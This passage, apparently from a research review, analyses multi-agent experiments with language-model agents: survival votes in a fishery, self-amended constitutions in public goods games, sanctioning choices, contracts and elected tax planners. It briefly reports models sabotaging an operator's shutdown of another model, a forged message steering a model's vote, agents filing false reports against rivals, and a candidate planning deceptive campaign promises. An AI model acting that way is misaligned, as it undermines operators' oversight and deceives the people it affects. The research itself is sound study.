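These tests measure somewhat different things. Under its own name, Sonnet 4.5 also agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with lower benchmark scores, so Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its low rate may reflect excessive deference. Still, a fixed level of self-preservation would not easily explain all three results.

The evidence for a stable wish to protect others is weaker. According to Rehm, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models would sabotage an operator's shutdown of another model without material loss to themselves. Voters in the fishery showed little such protectiveness once it was clear from the ballot that removing one peer would let the other four survive.

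In a smaller pilot of 672 ballots, Rehm found that threats, rewards for silence and other social pressure had no clear effect on approval. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly found that paraphrasing a prompt shifted a model's stated preferences among countries far less than changing the context, such as from a news article to a Reddit post. The changes that did affect votes in the fishery mostly altered what the removal would accomplish, when it would happen, whom it would affect, or what the agent was supposed to value.

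This gives considerable power to whoever supplies the information on the ballot. In a final exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when fish were abundant. The most effective message was a forged official correction, which falsely claimed that the lake could no longer feed everyone, that the victim had consented and that support after removal was guaranteed. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. A yes vote would have been defensible if those claims had been true, but the voter had no way to check them.

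## Amending a constitution by majority vote in a public goods game

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) gave groups of agents a constitution in ordinary English that they could amend by vote and then follow or ignore. This is a weaker kind of rule than the fishery's laws, which took effect whatever the agents later did. The study compared these self-made constitutions with ones that an automated search had found in advance.

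Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, start with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent can propose up to two amendments that add, change or repeal a rule. The agents vote without debate, and an amendment passes if it gets more yes than no votes. The program then pastes the adopted rules into every agent's instructions, much as Gupta and colleagues' lake simulation did with its winning policy. Other groups play with no constitution or with a fixed one found by search. Each version ran ten times in each of three games.

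### What a token is worth

In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds and decides how many to put into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by *m* and splits it equally among the surviving agents. An agent therefore earns

10 − own contribution + m × (total contributions) / (number of agents)

With six agents and a multiplier of 1.5, each contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to its giver. With a multiplier of 0.75, the giver gets back 0.125 tokens and the group has a net loss of 0.25 tokens.

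| Earnings in one round | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All six contribute 10 | 15 each | 7.5 each |
| Nobody contributes | 10 each | 10 each |
| One keeps everything, five contribute 10 | 22.5 for the one, 12.5 for the others | 16.25 for the one, 6.25 for the others |
| One contributes 10, five keep everything | 2.5 for the one, 12.5 for the others | 1.25 for the one, 11.25 for the others |

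Every ten rounds, an "overseer" built into the program eliminates the poorest agent. All agents get the same share of the pool, so two agents' earnings differ only by how much each kept. Unless someone uses punishment, the overseer therefore eliminates whichever agent has given the most so far, whatever the multiplier. An agent that gives everything while the others give nothing is 100 tokens behind them by round 10.

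Agents can also spend up to 3 tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. Punishing improves an agent's position relative to the target but worsens it relative to agents who don't punish. Punishing a free-rider is thus a second public goods problem, because only the punisher spends tokens but the whole group benefits if the free-rider starts contributing.

### What the stability score rewards

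The study rates each run with a "stability score":

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

In the public goods game, *P* is the agents' average wealth divided by what an agent would earn in 40 rounds of full contribution by everyone. *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* is the share of all tokens spent on punishment. (The main text describes *C* as free-riding within teams, but the appendix and the search instructions use punishment, and the published scores fit that definition.)

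The overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so *V* is one third in every run and adds a constant 0.1 to the score. The score therefore mostly measures average wealth. It does not reflect how equally the agents share it, and it counts punishment twice, once as conflict and once as wealth destroyed.

Eliminated agents stop earning, so even a group in which everyone always contributes everything reaches a *P* of only 0.75 and scores 0.475 at every multiplier. A group that contributes nothing scores 0.35 at a multiplier of 1.5, 0.475 at 1 and 0.60 at 0.75. At the lowest multiplier, the best possible group therefore contributes nothing to the pool and never punishes anyone.

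### Finding a constitution by search

The score and the search method come from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). Its six agents live on a small grid, where two teams gather wood, stone and gems for building projects. Agents can also attack or rob one another, and the overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least.

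The search starts with a constitution and tests it in simulated runs. GPT-OSS-120B then reads the constitution and the results and writes a revised version. Three populations of ten constitutions develop in parallel, and every five rounds the best from each population move to a neighboring one. After 30 rounds, the search selects the highest-scoring constitution.

| Constitution | Score (maximum 0.6) | Share of actions spent on messages and gifts |
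|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals and hoard resources | 0 | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Found by search | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The first rule of the constitution found by search requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it immediately. Under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, agents carrying wood often used the turn to announce that they had found it. The deposit rule did not appear until round 23 of the search, which suggests that the method depends heavily on trial and error.

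Claude had no trials in which to test its draft. Kumar and colleagues write that it knew the objective, but the prompt they print omits the score and describes the game as having no explicit winner. Claude's lower result therefore reflects a first draft written without a stated goal.

### Results at three multipliers

Niranjani and colleagues ran the same kind of search for the public goods game at a multiplier of 1.5, then kept the resulting constitution fixed while changing the multiplier. The averages below come from the individual runs in the appendix.

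| Multiplier | No constitution | Self-made constitution | Searched constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Agents almost always followed the searched constitution's instruction to contribute all 10 tokens every round, which brought the group close to the full-contribution score of 0.475 at every multiplier. That score is excellent at a multiplier of 1.5, but at 0.75 it is worse than the score with no constitution.

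The searched constitution's lead at 1.5 is probably due partly to its taking effect earlier. It applies from the first round, while the voting schedule suggests that self-governing groups play ten rounds before they can adopt anything. Those rounds account for a third of all the tokens handed out, because all six agents are still alive. A group that played them as groups without a constitution do, then adopted the searched constitution and obeyed it perfectly, would score only about 0.43. The delay would therefore account for nearly half the gap between 0.380 and 0.470.

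The search also had more help than a self-governing group. Its instructions included the score formula and the cost of punishment, and stated that full contribution was best for the group. The search could also test proposals on whole games, while a self-governing group plays only one.

The other two games add less evidence. In the gridworld, the constitution found by search scored 0.458, the ones the agents wrote themselves scored 0.319, and having no constitution scored 0.257, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = .18). The rules found by search are nearly word for word the seven that Kumar and colleagues had already published, so they hardly count as an independent success for the search method. All six agents died in every gridworld run, because the overseer removes one every ten turns and the game lasts 80. In the trading game, where agents bargain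 in pairs over goods with private values, all three versions scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

### Did the self-made rules follow the incentives?

Niranjani and colleagues attribute the reversal at 0.75 to a difference in information. The search used only a multiplier of 1.5, while the agents could see the current multiplier and wrote rules to suit it. The claim about the search is clearly right, but the claim about the agents doesn't fit the numbers very well.

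At a multiplier of 1, contributing doesn't change the group's total wealth because every token comes back to someone, so only punishment can reduce it. Each group receives 1,800 tokens over a game, but groups without a constitution ended with about 1,570 and groups with a self-made one with about 1,755. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens of wealth, the one spent and the 3 taken. The losses therefore imply about 58 punishment tokens per game without a constitution and 11 with a self-made one. The conflict term implied by the scores gives the same two numbers, although the appendix describes conflict as zero in all of these runs.

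The same calculation gives estimates for the other multipliers, including how much the agents contributed.

| | No constitution, 1.5 | Self-made, 1.5 | No constitution, 0.75 | Self-made, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 14% | 34% | 1% | 35% |
| Punishment tokens per game | 55 | 20 | 72 | 16 |

Groups with self-made constitutions contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing helped the group or hurt it. Groups with no constitution did adjust to the lower multiplier of 0.75 and stopped contributing almost entirely, but they still scored lower because they wasted so much on punishing one another. Self-government seems to have helped at this multiplier by reducing punishment, which outweighed the tokens that the groups lost through the pool. Its advantage over no constitution is fairly uncertain here (p = .037, before any correction for the study's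 18 comparisons).

The gridworld hints at the same effect. Attacks and thefts averaged 2.7 per run without a constitution and 1.6 with a self-made one.

Self-made rules made groups richer at all three multipliers, but the groups settled on moderate cooperation at both 1.5 and 0.75. A group that was good at working out its collective interest would have required full contribution at 1.5 and none at 0.75.

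### Penalties that nobody imposed

In 30 runs, no self-governing group adopted costly peer punishment, meaning a rule under which an agent pays from its own wealth to reduce another agent's. The study claims more broadly that no group ever proposed punishment, though its appendix narrows the claim to this costly kind. Taken literally, the broad claim is wrong, because the paper's classification table shows that 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty and 27 adopted a minimum contribution. The accompanying text says that roughly half adopted penalties, which doesn't match the table.

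The adopted penalties depend on some authority to carry them out. The public goods group with the highest score in the main comparison, 0.419, required players to contribute "at least 1% of their current wealth each round" and declared that the system would automatically correct anyone who fell short, but nothing in the program did this. The rule was also very weak, since a player with 100 tokens had to contribute only one.

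Other groups wrote rules that resembled personnel policies. One gridworld constitution assigned a mentor to agents that missed their contribution target and gave the mentor a 7 percent bonus. A trading group put underperformers on a "performance improvement plan" and exempted traders with good five-round averages from elimination, even if they were the lowest performers at a review. The overseer, a few lines of code, kept eliminating the lowest performer despite the exemption.

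Half the groups adopted some form of redistribution. It's hard to tell whether the agents were concerned for the poor or wanted insurance, since any of them might be the poorest at the next review. Redistribution couldn't have saved lives, because some agent would always be last and no rule could move any tokens.

The searched constitution's version is much blunter. An agent that sees a player contribute less than 10 must "punish that player with one token". If one agent keeps everything and the other five obey, the free-rider's payoff drops from 22.5 tokens to 7.5, half of what it would have earned by contributing. Three punishers are enough to ensure that free-riding earns less than contributing in that round.

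The punishment rule may not be the reason the searched constitution succeeded. Agents under it contributed about 97 percent of their tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 and spent only a few tokens per game on punishment. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, or they may simply have followed the instruction to contribute 10. Running the constitution without its punishment rule would distinguish between these explanations.

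### Why no group required its members to punish

Nearly every self-governing group legislated sanctions on its own members, at least on paper, although Niranjani and colleagues argue that such groups are reluctant to do so. The agents weren't averse to punishing either, since groups without a constitution did it a lot. But the self-made constitutions don't make any member responsible for paying for enforcement.

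The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because only the ten public goods runs offered a punishment action. Agents in the gridworld could attack or steal, which might serve as a deterrent, but the trading game had nothing comparable. The classification also searched for keywords only in adopted rules, so it missed any that agents proposed and then voted down. Rejected proposals matter because in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents readily drafted laws to remove members and showed reluctance only when voting on them.

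The prompts offer a simpler explanation. In the fishery, the instructions for writing laws listed penalties and membership among the things a law could change. The proposal prompt in the public goods game never mentions the punishment action, although agents see it in their instructions for playing each round. It tells agents to look for gaps in the constitution and to balance survival and productivity, and the voting prompt has them judge whether an amendment will improve stability and cooperation. This wording encourages agents to write something like a policy document. The search instructions, by contrast, listed the punishment action with its exact price and effect.

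GPT-OSS-120B was clearly able to write the missing rule, because it also produced the searched constitution. It may still be less likely than most models to propose such a rule when it plays a member of the group, and only tests on other models can settle that. Even one model's behavior in these games can change a lot during training. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), when nobody could punish, a model trained on collective rewards contributed 81 percent of its tokens at training step 100 and 31 percent at step 150. With punishment available, it contributed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

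Models also seem to write policy prose on a first attempt, whether or not they belong to the group. Claude was an outsider when it wrote rules for Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, so it had no fellow members to spare, yet it still wrote general advice such as "Compete Honorably" and "Adapt to Circumstances". The search began to produce direct commands after its drafts had failed in play. This pattern fits the difference between the constitutions at least as well as reluctance does.

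People can also be reluctant to allow punishment, but their reluctance can fade. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) had groups of four students vote on whether members could pay to punish those who contributed less than average, exactly the average, or more than average. In the first vote, the most common outcome was to ban all punishment. By the last, nearly every group allowed it against low contributors. None of the 160 group votes allowed it against high contributors. Groups that permitted punishment only for low contributions contributed more and earned more than groups that banned it.

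Those students had two advantages over the agents. The ballot listed punishment, so nobody had to think of it, and before each later vote the students saw how the other groups in the room had done under their own rules. The agents had at most four votes and never saw another group's results. Adding the punishment action to the proposal prompt would be an easy first test. If agents then proposed punishment and voted it down, that would be much stronger evidence that they are reluctant to punish.

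## Choosing whether to live under sanctions

Agents in Niranjani and colleagues' constitution experiment could punish one another regardless of which rules they voted for. In other experiments, participants choose whether to live under sanctions, either by agreeing on them as a group or by moving to a group that has them. Researchers tried both methods with people before trying either with language models.

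### What people chose

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested an old claim in political theory that promises don't hold unless an outside authority enforces them. Participants drew on a common-pool resource. Some groups could only talk, once or repeatedly, some could only sanction one another, and some could talk once and then sanction repeatedly. Groups that talked and chose their own sanctions did better than groups whose sanctions the experimenters imposed.

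That comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of talking, because groups with sanctions alone could not talk. DeCaro and colleagues later ran an experiment in which some groups received a rule that another group had voted for, and it gives clearer evidence that choosing matters in itself. The value of talking also depends on how much damage one member can do. Mestelman et al. (2014) report that in experiments of this kind, groups earned nearly 100 percent of the best possible return when members could put little effort into harvesting, but about 60 percent when they could put in more.

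In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt the 1992 experiment with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. The original is famous enough that it may appear in the models' training data, so an agent could produce the expected outcome without responding to the incentives. This makes Dante's second set of tests more useful, since it varies the models, prompts, bargaining rules and forms of governance, and adds hostile agents.

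Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let players in a public goods game move between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group with no sanctions. Many avoided sanctions at first, but by the final periods 92.9 percent had joined the sanctioning group. Sanctions did not require a vote, and players who disliked them could stay out.

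### Two groups, one choice

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joins either the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, agents then see one another's contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent on rewarding an agent gives it 1 token, and each token spent on punishing an agent takes 3 away.

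The agents can't talk, and the program shuffles their labels every round, so no agent can build a reputation or retaliate against a particular agent in a later round. Their prompts describe the rules but don't set a goal.

If all seven join the sanctioning group and nobody uses sanctions, they earn the following amounts.

| Contributions | Earnings in one round |
|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | 52 each |
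| Nobody contributes | 40 each |
| One keeps everything, six contribute 20 | 67.4 for the one, 47.4 for the others |
| One contributes 20, six keep everything | 24.6 for the one, 44.6 for the others |

These figures include the 20 tokens for sanctions, which agents keep if they don't spend them. According to the paper, only the sanctioning group received these tokens, which would make joining it worth 20 tokens a round. But the reported earnings are possible only if both groups received them. Agents running on o1-mini chose the sanction-free group 72 percent of the time and contributed little, yet earned 39.8 tokens a round. If the sanction-free group hadn't received the extra tokens, these agents could have averaged at most 28.8.

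An agent that free-rides on six full contributors earns 67.4 tokens, 15.4 more than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. If each of the six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than if it had contributed. If only five do, it ends with 52.4 and is still slightly better off. Each of the six would prefer to leave the punishing to the other five. Punishers faced the same second free-rider problem in Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game.

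A reward token moves one token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment token again destroys four.

### Who joined and who paid

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game between January and March 2025. Four of the models were ordinary chat models, and the others were early reasoning models. In the table, an agent is free-riding in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

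| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% | near 0 | 1.66 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
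| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figures for joining and free-riding come from the final periods, after people had learned how the groups worked, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game.

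Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types. The four chat models became more cooperative over time, while o1-mini left the sanctioning group and eventually contributed nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched between cooperating and defecting, but each played only one game because of the cost, so the "unstable" type is based on just two runs.

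Every model handed out more rewards than punishments, unlike people. The researchers ask whether the models understand deterrence. The models may not, but relying on rewards served these groups fairly well. If nobody punishes, average earnings should equal 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so any shortfall is the amount lost to punishment. GPT-4o's groups would have averaged 48.2 tokens without punishment and earned 48.1, the most of any model. Llama's groups contributed 5 tokens more per agent but earned less, because each agent lost about 4 tokens per round to punishment. High-effort o3-mini agents lost more than 10 and ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

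### Was reasoning the cause?

Each of the four chat models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, but the models also differ in training, not only in reasoning. Within a single model, o3-mini, contributions increased with more reasoning. Its average rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort, although the second figure comes from one run.

The agents' stated reasons fit the paper's explanation better. GPT-4o labeled each justification using a list of 15 strategies. When deciding how much to contribute, agents in the cooperative group of models appealed to cooperation 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini. They almost never argued for free-riding, while o1-mini did so in 28.3 percent of its justifications. One o1-mini agent reasoned that with no way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, which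 is correct within a single round of the sanction-free group.

A Llama agent justified contributing all 20 tokens by saying that this would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This reasoning is wrong unless other agents reward the contribution, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver. Llama's contributions also barely responded to the rules, staying between 92 and 95 percent of the endowment when the researchers changed the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.2 or 2.5, weakened punishment, made it more expensive or halved the endowment. Only doubling the endowment lowered them noticeably, to 86 percent. Llama may have cooperated more out of habit than from a judgment about what the group needed.

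o1-mini responded to the rules in a way that is hard to call rational. When the multiplier rose to 2.5, making each contribution more valuable to everyone, its average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. When a new prompt described the game as a "community project" and the sanctioning group as "accountable", free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent with the payoffs unchanged. Each of these variations is a single run, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

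### Newer models, with contracts to sign

The models in that study are now old, and a later experiment suggests that the difference between reasoning and chat models has since narrowed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a three-player public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected when the games had no mechanism to support cooperation. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off.

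Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, and in the public goods game it free-rode in about 80 percent of cases. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a slightly later version of GPT-4o never free-rode. The games differ in several ways. Most notably, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points, whereas the earlier prompts named no goal. Their result is therefore better evidence of how models follow a selfish instruction than of how they behave without one.

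The researchers then added mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

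A mediator achieves something similar without payments. It follows a published plan to choose moves for any player that delegates to it. For example, it can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. An agent that refuses to delegate and defects then faces a defector, so it earns 1 instead of 2.

The researchers, not the agents, choose which of these systems each game uses, but the agents write its terms. Each agent drafts a contract or a mediator's plan, then votes by approving as many drafts as it likes. The program breaks ties at random, and each agent then decides whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

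In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows the results after a simulated process in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, with their recent record | 0.32 | not calculated |
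| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation under every type of mechanism they tested, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also a stable outcome, so the theory doesn't predict which one a group will reach. Contracts probably did best because the best move was usually obvious once agents had signed.

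In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts the models proposed would have made full cooperation at least as good for each player as any alternative, whatever the other players did. In most games, at least one proposed contract won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, most models' contracts succeeded only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

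The gains were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14 on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Some agents profited at the expense of others, either through contract payments or by defecting while others cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude could be too nice to players who occasionally defected.

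These contracts work much like fines that members adopt in advance, and they avoid the second free-rider problem because the program collects the payments. They are also relevant to the lack of costly peer punishment in Niranjani and colleagues' constitutions, because models can usually write down who pays whom and for what when explicitly asked to.

### Sanctions aimed at rivals

In a contract, the payment follows automatically from what a player did. If agents instead have to accuse one another, they can use accusations to get rid of competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulations in which agents could report rule-breakers and the program removed any reported agent. Half the agents were "bad", either trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or prompted to win at all costs.

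In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, the agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports, and the program removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In a fishery adapted from GovSim, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. An agent selling a product benefits from removing any competitor, but an agent that fishes gains most from removing overfishers. The agents in the fishery may therefore have reported accurately out of self-interest. Agents that were only told to win aggressively, not trained on harmful material, filed false reports in the fishery far more often.

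Accusers lose nothing by reporting, so they have no reason to leave it to others, but they can also easily abuse it. Ye and Steinhardt reduced the abuse by scoring each agent's reliability over time and penalizing repeated false reports more heavily. At the same rate of removing bad agents, their best version removed half as many good ones. The agents had no say in these rules. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues more generally that sanctions need surrounding institutions to make them understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Permanent removal after a single unexamined report lacks the last two qualities.

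### Why reasoning seems to help in one game and hurt in another

Extended reasoning helped groups pass laws that prevented starvation in Rehm's code-based fishery. Reasoning models also did better in the GovSim replication by van Erven and colleagues. *Corrupted by Reasoning* seems to contradict both findings.

The payoffs explain part of the conflict. In the lake game, even a selfish agent has reason to limit its catch if it plans ahead, but in the public goods game an agent loses most of each token it contributes unless others respond to the contribution. A model that became better at working out its own interest could therefore take fewer fish and contribute fewer tokens without caring any more or less about the group.

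The agents were also making different kinds of decisions. An agent that votes for a binding law loses little unless the law passes, in which case it applies to everyone, while an agent that contributes privately gives up its tokens whether or not anyone else contributes. The same selfish agent could sensibly vote for the law and contribute nothing privately.

The evidence for a harmful effect is also weaker. Rehm ran the same models with and without extended reasoning, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly compared different models. *CoopEval* has one comparison like Rehm's, in which reasoning made little difference, far less than adding a mediator did. With no mechanism, Gemini averaged 0.09 with reasoning and 0.13 without it. With a mediator, it averaged 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it.

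Differences between the tasks still don't explain why o1-mini avoided the sanctioning group. That choice is the public goods game's closest equivalent to Rehm's votes on laws, and an agent that calculated well could have seen the advantage of joining a group whose members had a reason to contribute. The people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment learned this within one game. o1-mini cited its own payoff in about 94 percent of its explanations for its choice of group, as did the cooperative models. But it also cited risk in 37 percent, compared with 6 percent for the cooperative models, and a wish to avoid complexity in 27 percent, compared with less than 1 percent. The rate of joining didn't rise or fall steadily with more reasoning. o3-mini joined the sanctioning group 43 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, 100 percent at medium and 70 percent at high.

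## Voting on taxes and on who holds power

Unlike a fine, a tax can fall on an agent that has broken no rule, and the revenue can go to the agents that voted for it. In Rehm's code-based fishery, groups used a shared treasury to keep members from starving, but a majority could use the same treasury to enrich itself. AgentElect's leaders could only recommend a harvest limit, whereas an elected tax planner can take income from everyone else.

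### A tax vote in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether agents obey a tax law and change it by vote. They placed 25 taxpayer agents in the video game Minecraft, each with an occupation and a stock of goods. The agents could gather materials, move around and talk freely. Every two minutes they received a signal to put 20 percent of their goods into a community chest. Three influencers campaigned for either lower or higher taxes, and a remote election manager ran the vote.

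| Minute | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Five tax collections under the original 20 percent rule |
| 5 | Taxpayers and influencers commented on the constitution |
| 6 | The manager turned their comments into amendments |
| 7 | Taxpayers voted yes, no or abstain on each amendment |
| 8 | The manager wrote the amendments that passed into the constitution |
| 10 to 20 | Everyone received the new text, and five more collections followed |

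The simulation had no police, so paying was voluntary. Taxpayers still deposited about 20 percent on average in the first half. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and average payments fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. Over five collections, an agent that gathered nothing new would keep 33 percent of its goods if it paid 20 percent each time, and 62 percent if it paid 9 percent.

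A control experiment supports the idea that the agents were following the written law. The researchers froze the constitution while the influencers campaigned as before, and payments stayed constant. In another control, they removed the parts of the agents that handled social awareness, goals and checking against reality. Payments then rose in the second half whichever side the influencers took. Each version had only four runs per side.

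The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The prompt for one anti-tax influencer already stated that the rate should be around 5 to 10 percent, the same range that ended up in the constitution. The influencers also sent comments to the election manager, who was instructed to draft amendments reflecting all opinions. That range could therefore have reached the ballot even if the influencers had persuaded no taxpayers.

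Taxpayers still had to approve it, and their own comments leaned toward whichever side was campaigning. But every run had influencers on exactly one side, so it's unclear how much the three influencers' persistent campaigning changed the outcome. The request for comments also included questions about what should change and what limited the agents, which encourages even satisfied taxpayers to propose amendments.

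The vote was also a weak test of self-interest, because everyone faced the same rate and the paper describes no scheme for sharing out the contents of the chest. If taxpayers got nothing back, purely selfish ones should have voted for the lowest rate available, but some groups raised their own taxes.

### Two voters against a third

A conflict of interest is easier to see in a simple example. Suppose three agents each start with 100 coins, and any two of them can pass a transfer of any size.

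| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B take 60 from C | 130 | 130 | 40 |
| B and C take 100 from A | 30 | 150 | 120 |
| A and C take 120 from B | 100 | 30 | 170 |

As long as one agent has any coins, the other two can vote to take them and both gain, so the next vote can overturn any division. The loser can also break up a majority by offering one of its members a better deal.

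Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, let agents elect the planner who sets their taxes. Each worker chooses its weekly hours and earns its skill level times those hours. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program shares the revenue equally:

income after tax = earnings − own tax + (total tax) / (number of workers)

A worker's utility rises with this income and falls with the hours it works. In the "bounded" version, utility also drops when the worker is dissatisfied with its taxes. The worker judges them from the viewpoint of a persona, such as a teacher who supports public services or an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, explains that the workers elect one of themselves and that the winner doesn't have to keep its campaign promises. One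 sample candidate in the paper wanted a tax plan that protected its own investments "while sounding fair to the median voter".

In a bounded society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utilities stayed around $8,000, while the third worker's was roughly $6,000. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses".

### Why the third worker may not have been exploited

The tax rules make this interpretation doubtful. A planner can't target a particular agent, because tax depends only on income and everyone gets the same rebate. The next table shows the effect of a 30 percent tax on income above 60, with the revenue shared equally.

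| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C earns the most: before tax | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| After tax and rebate | 66 | 66 | 108 |
| C earns the least: before tax | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| After tax and rebate | 114 | 114 | 72 |

A and B can profit from taxing a richer C, but not a poorer one. If they taxed the first 60 units of income instead, all three would pay the same amount and get it back. A richer C can partly protect itself by working less. Under a 100 percent tax on income above 60, C would get back only a third of each extra unit through the rebate. If that wasn't worth the extra hours, C would stop at 60 and the tax would raise nothing.

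In Kleiner's version, every rate lies between 0 and 100 percent, so a tax can narrow the gap between two incomes but cannot reverse their order. If the same limits applied in the three-worker run and the third worker had the lowest income after tax, it must also have earned the least before tax, and taxation would have narrowed the gap.

The difference in utility could instead come from lower skill, longer hours or the penalty for dissatisfaction. That penalty can halve a worker's utility over a mismatch in a single bracket, so a majority could hurt a poorer third worker by choosing rates that suited only its own personas. But the paper doesn't report the three workers' skills or how the third would have fared under an appointed planner, and it shows only one run.

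### A hundred voters

In a society of 100 workers and three tax brackets, the planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the taxes. Social welfare jumped when a planner found an unusually good tax schedule and drifted when a poor schedule prevailed. Karten and colleagues conclude that this turnover can outperform a fixed schedule that is optimal under economic theory.

Two differences could explain why no pair of workers dominated. A majority of 100 takes 51 votes, so two workers can't form one as they can in a society of three. The larger society also had only three tax brackets, so a planner couldn't raise taxes on one worker without raising them on many other voters. In the bounded setting used elsewhere in the paper, workers face seven brackets, enough for each of three workers to have a separate one, so the two societies probably differed in their brackets as well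 as their size.

Turnover may have helped by making the planners experiment. In tests with an appointed planner, removing the instruction to explore new tax schedules lowered welfare from 84.9 to 77.9 percent of the optimum. A newly elected planner that discards its predecessor's schedule does some exploring without being told to. If this is the main benefit of turnover, replacing the planner at random each year should work nearly as well as an election.

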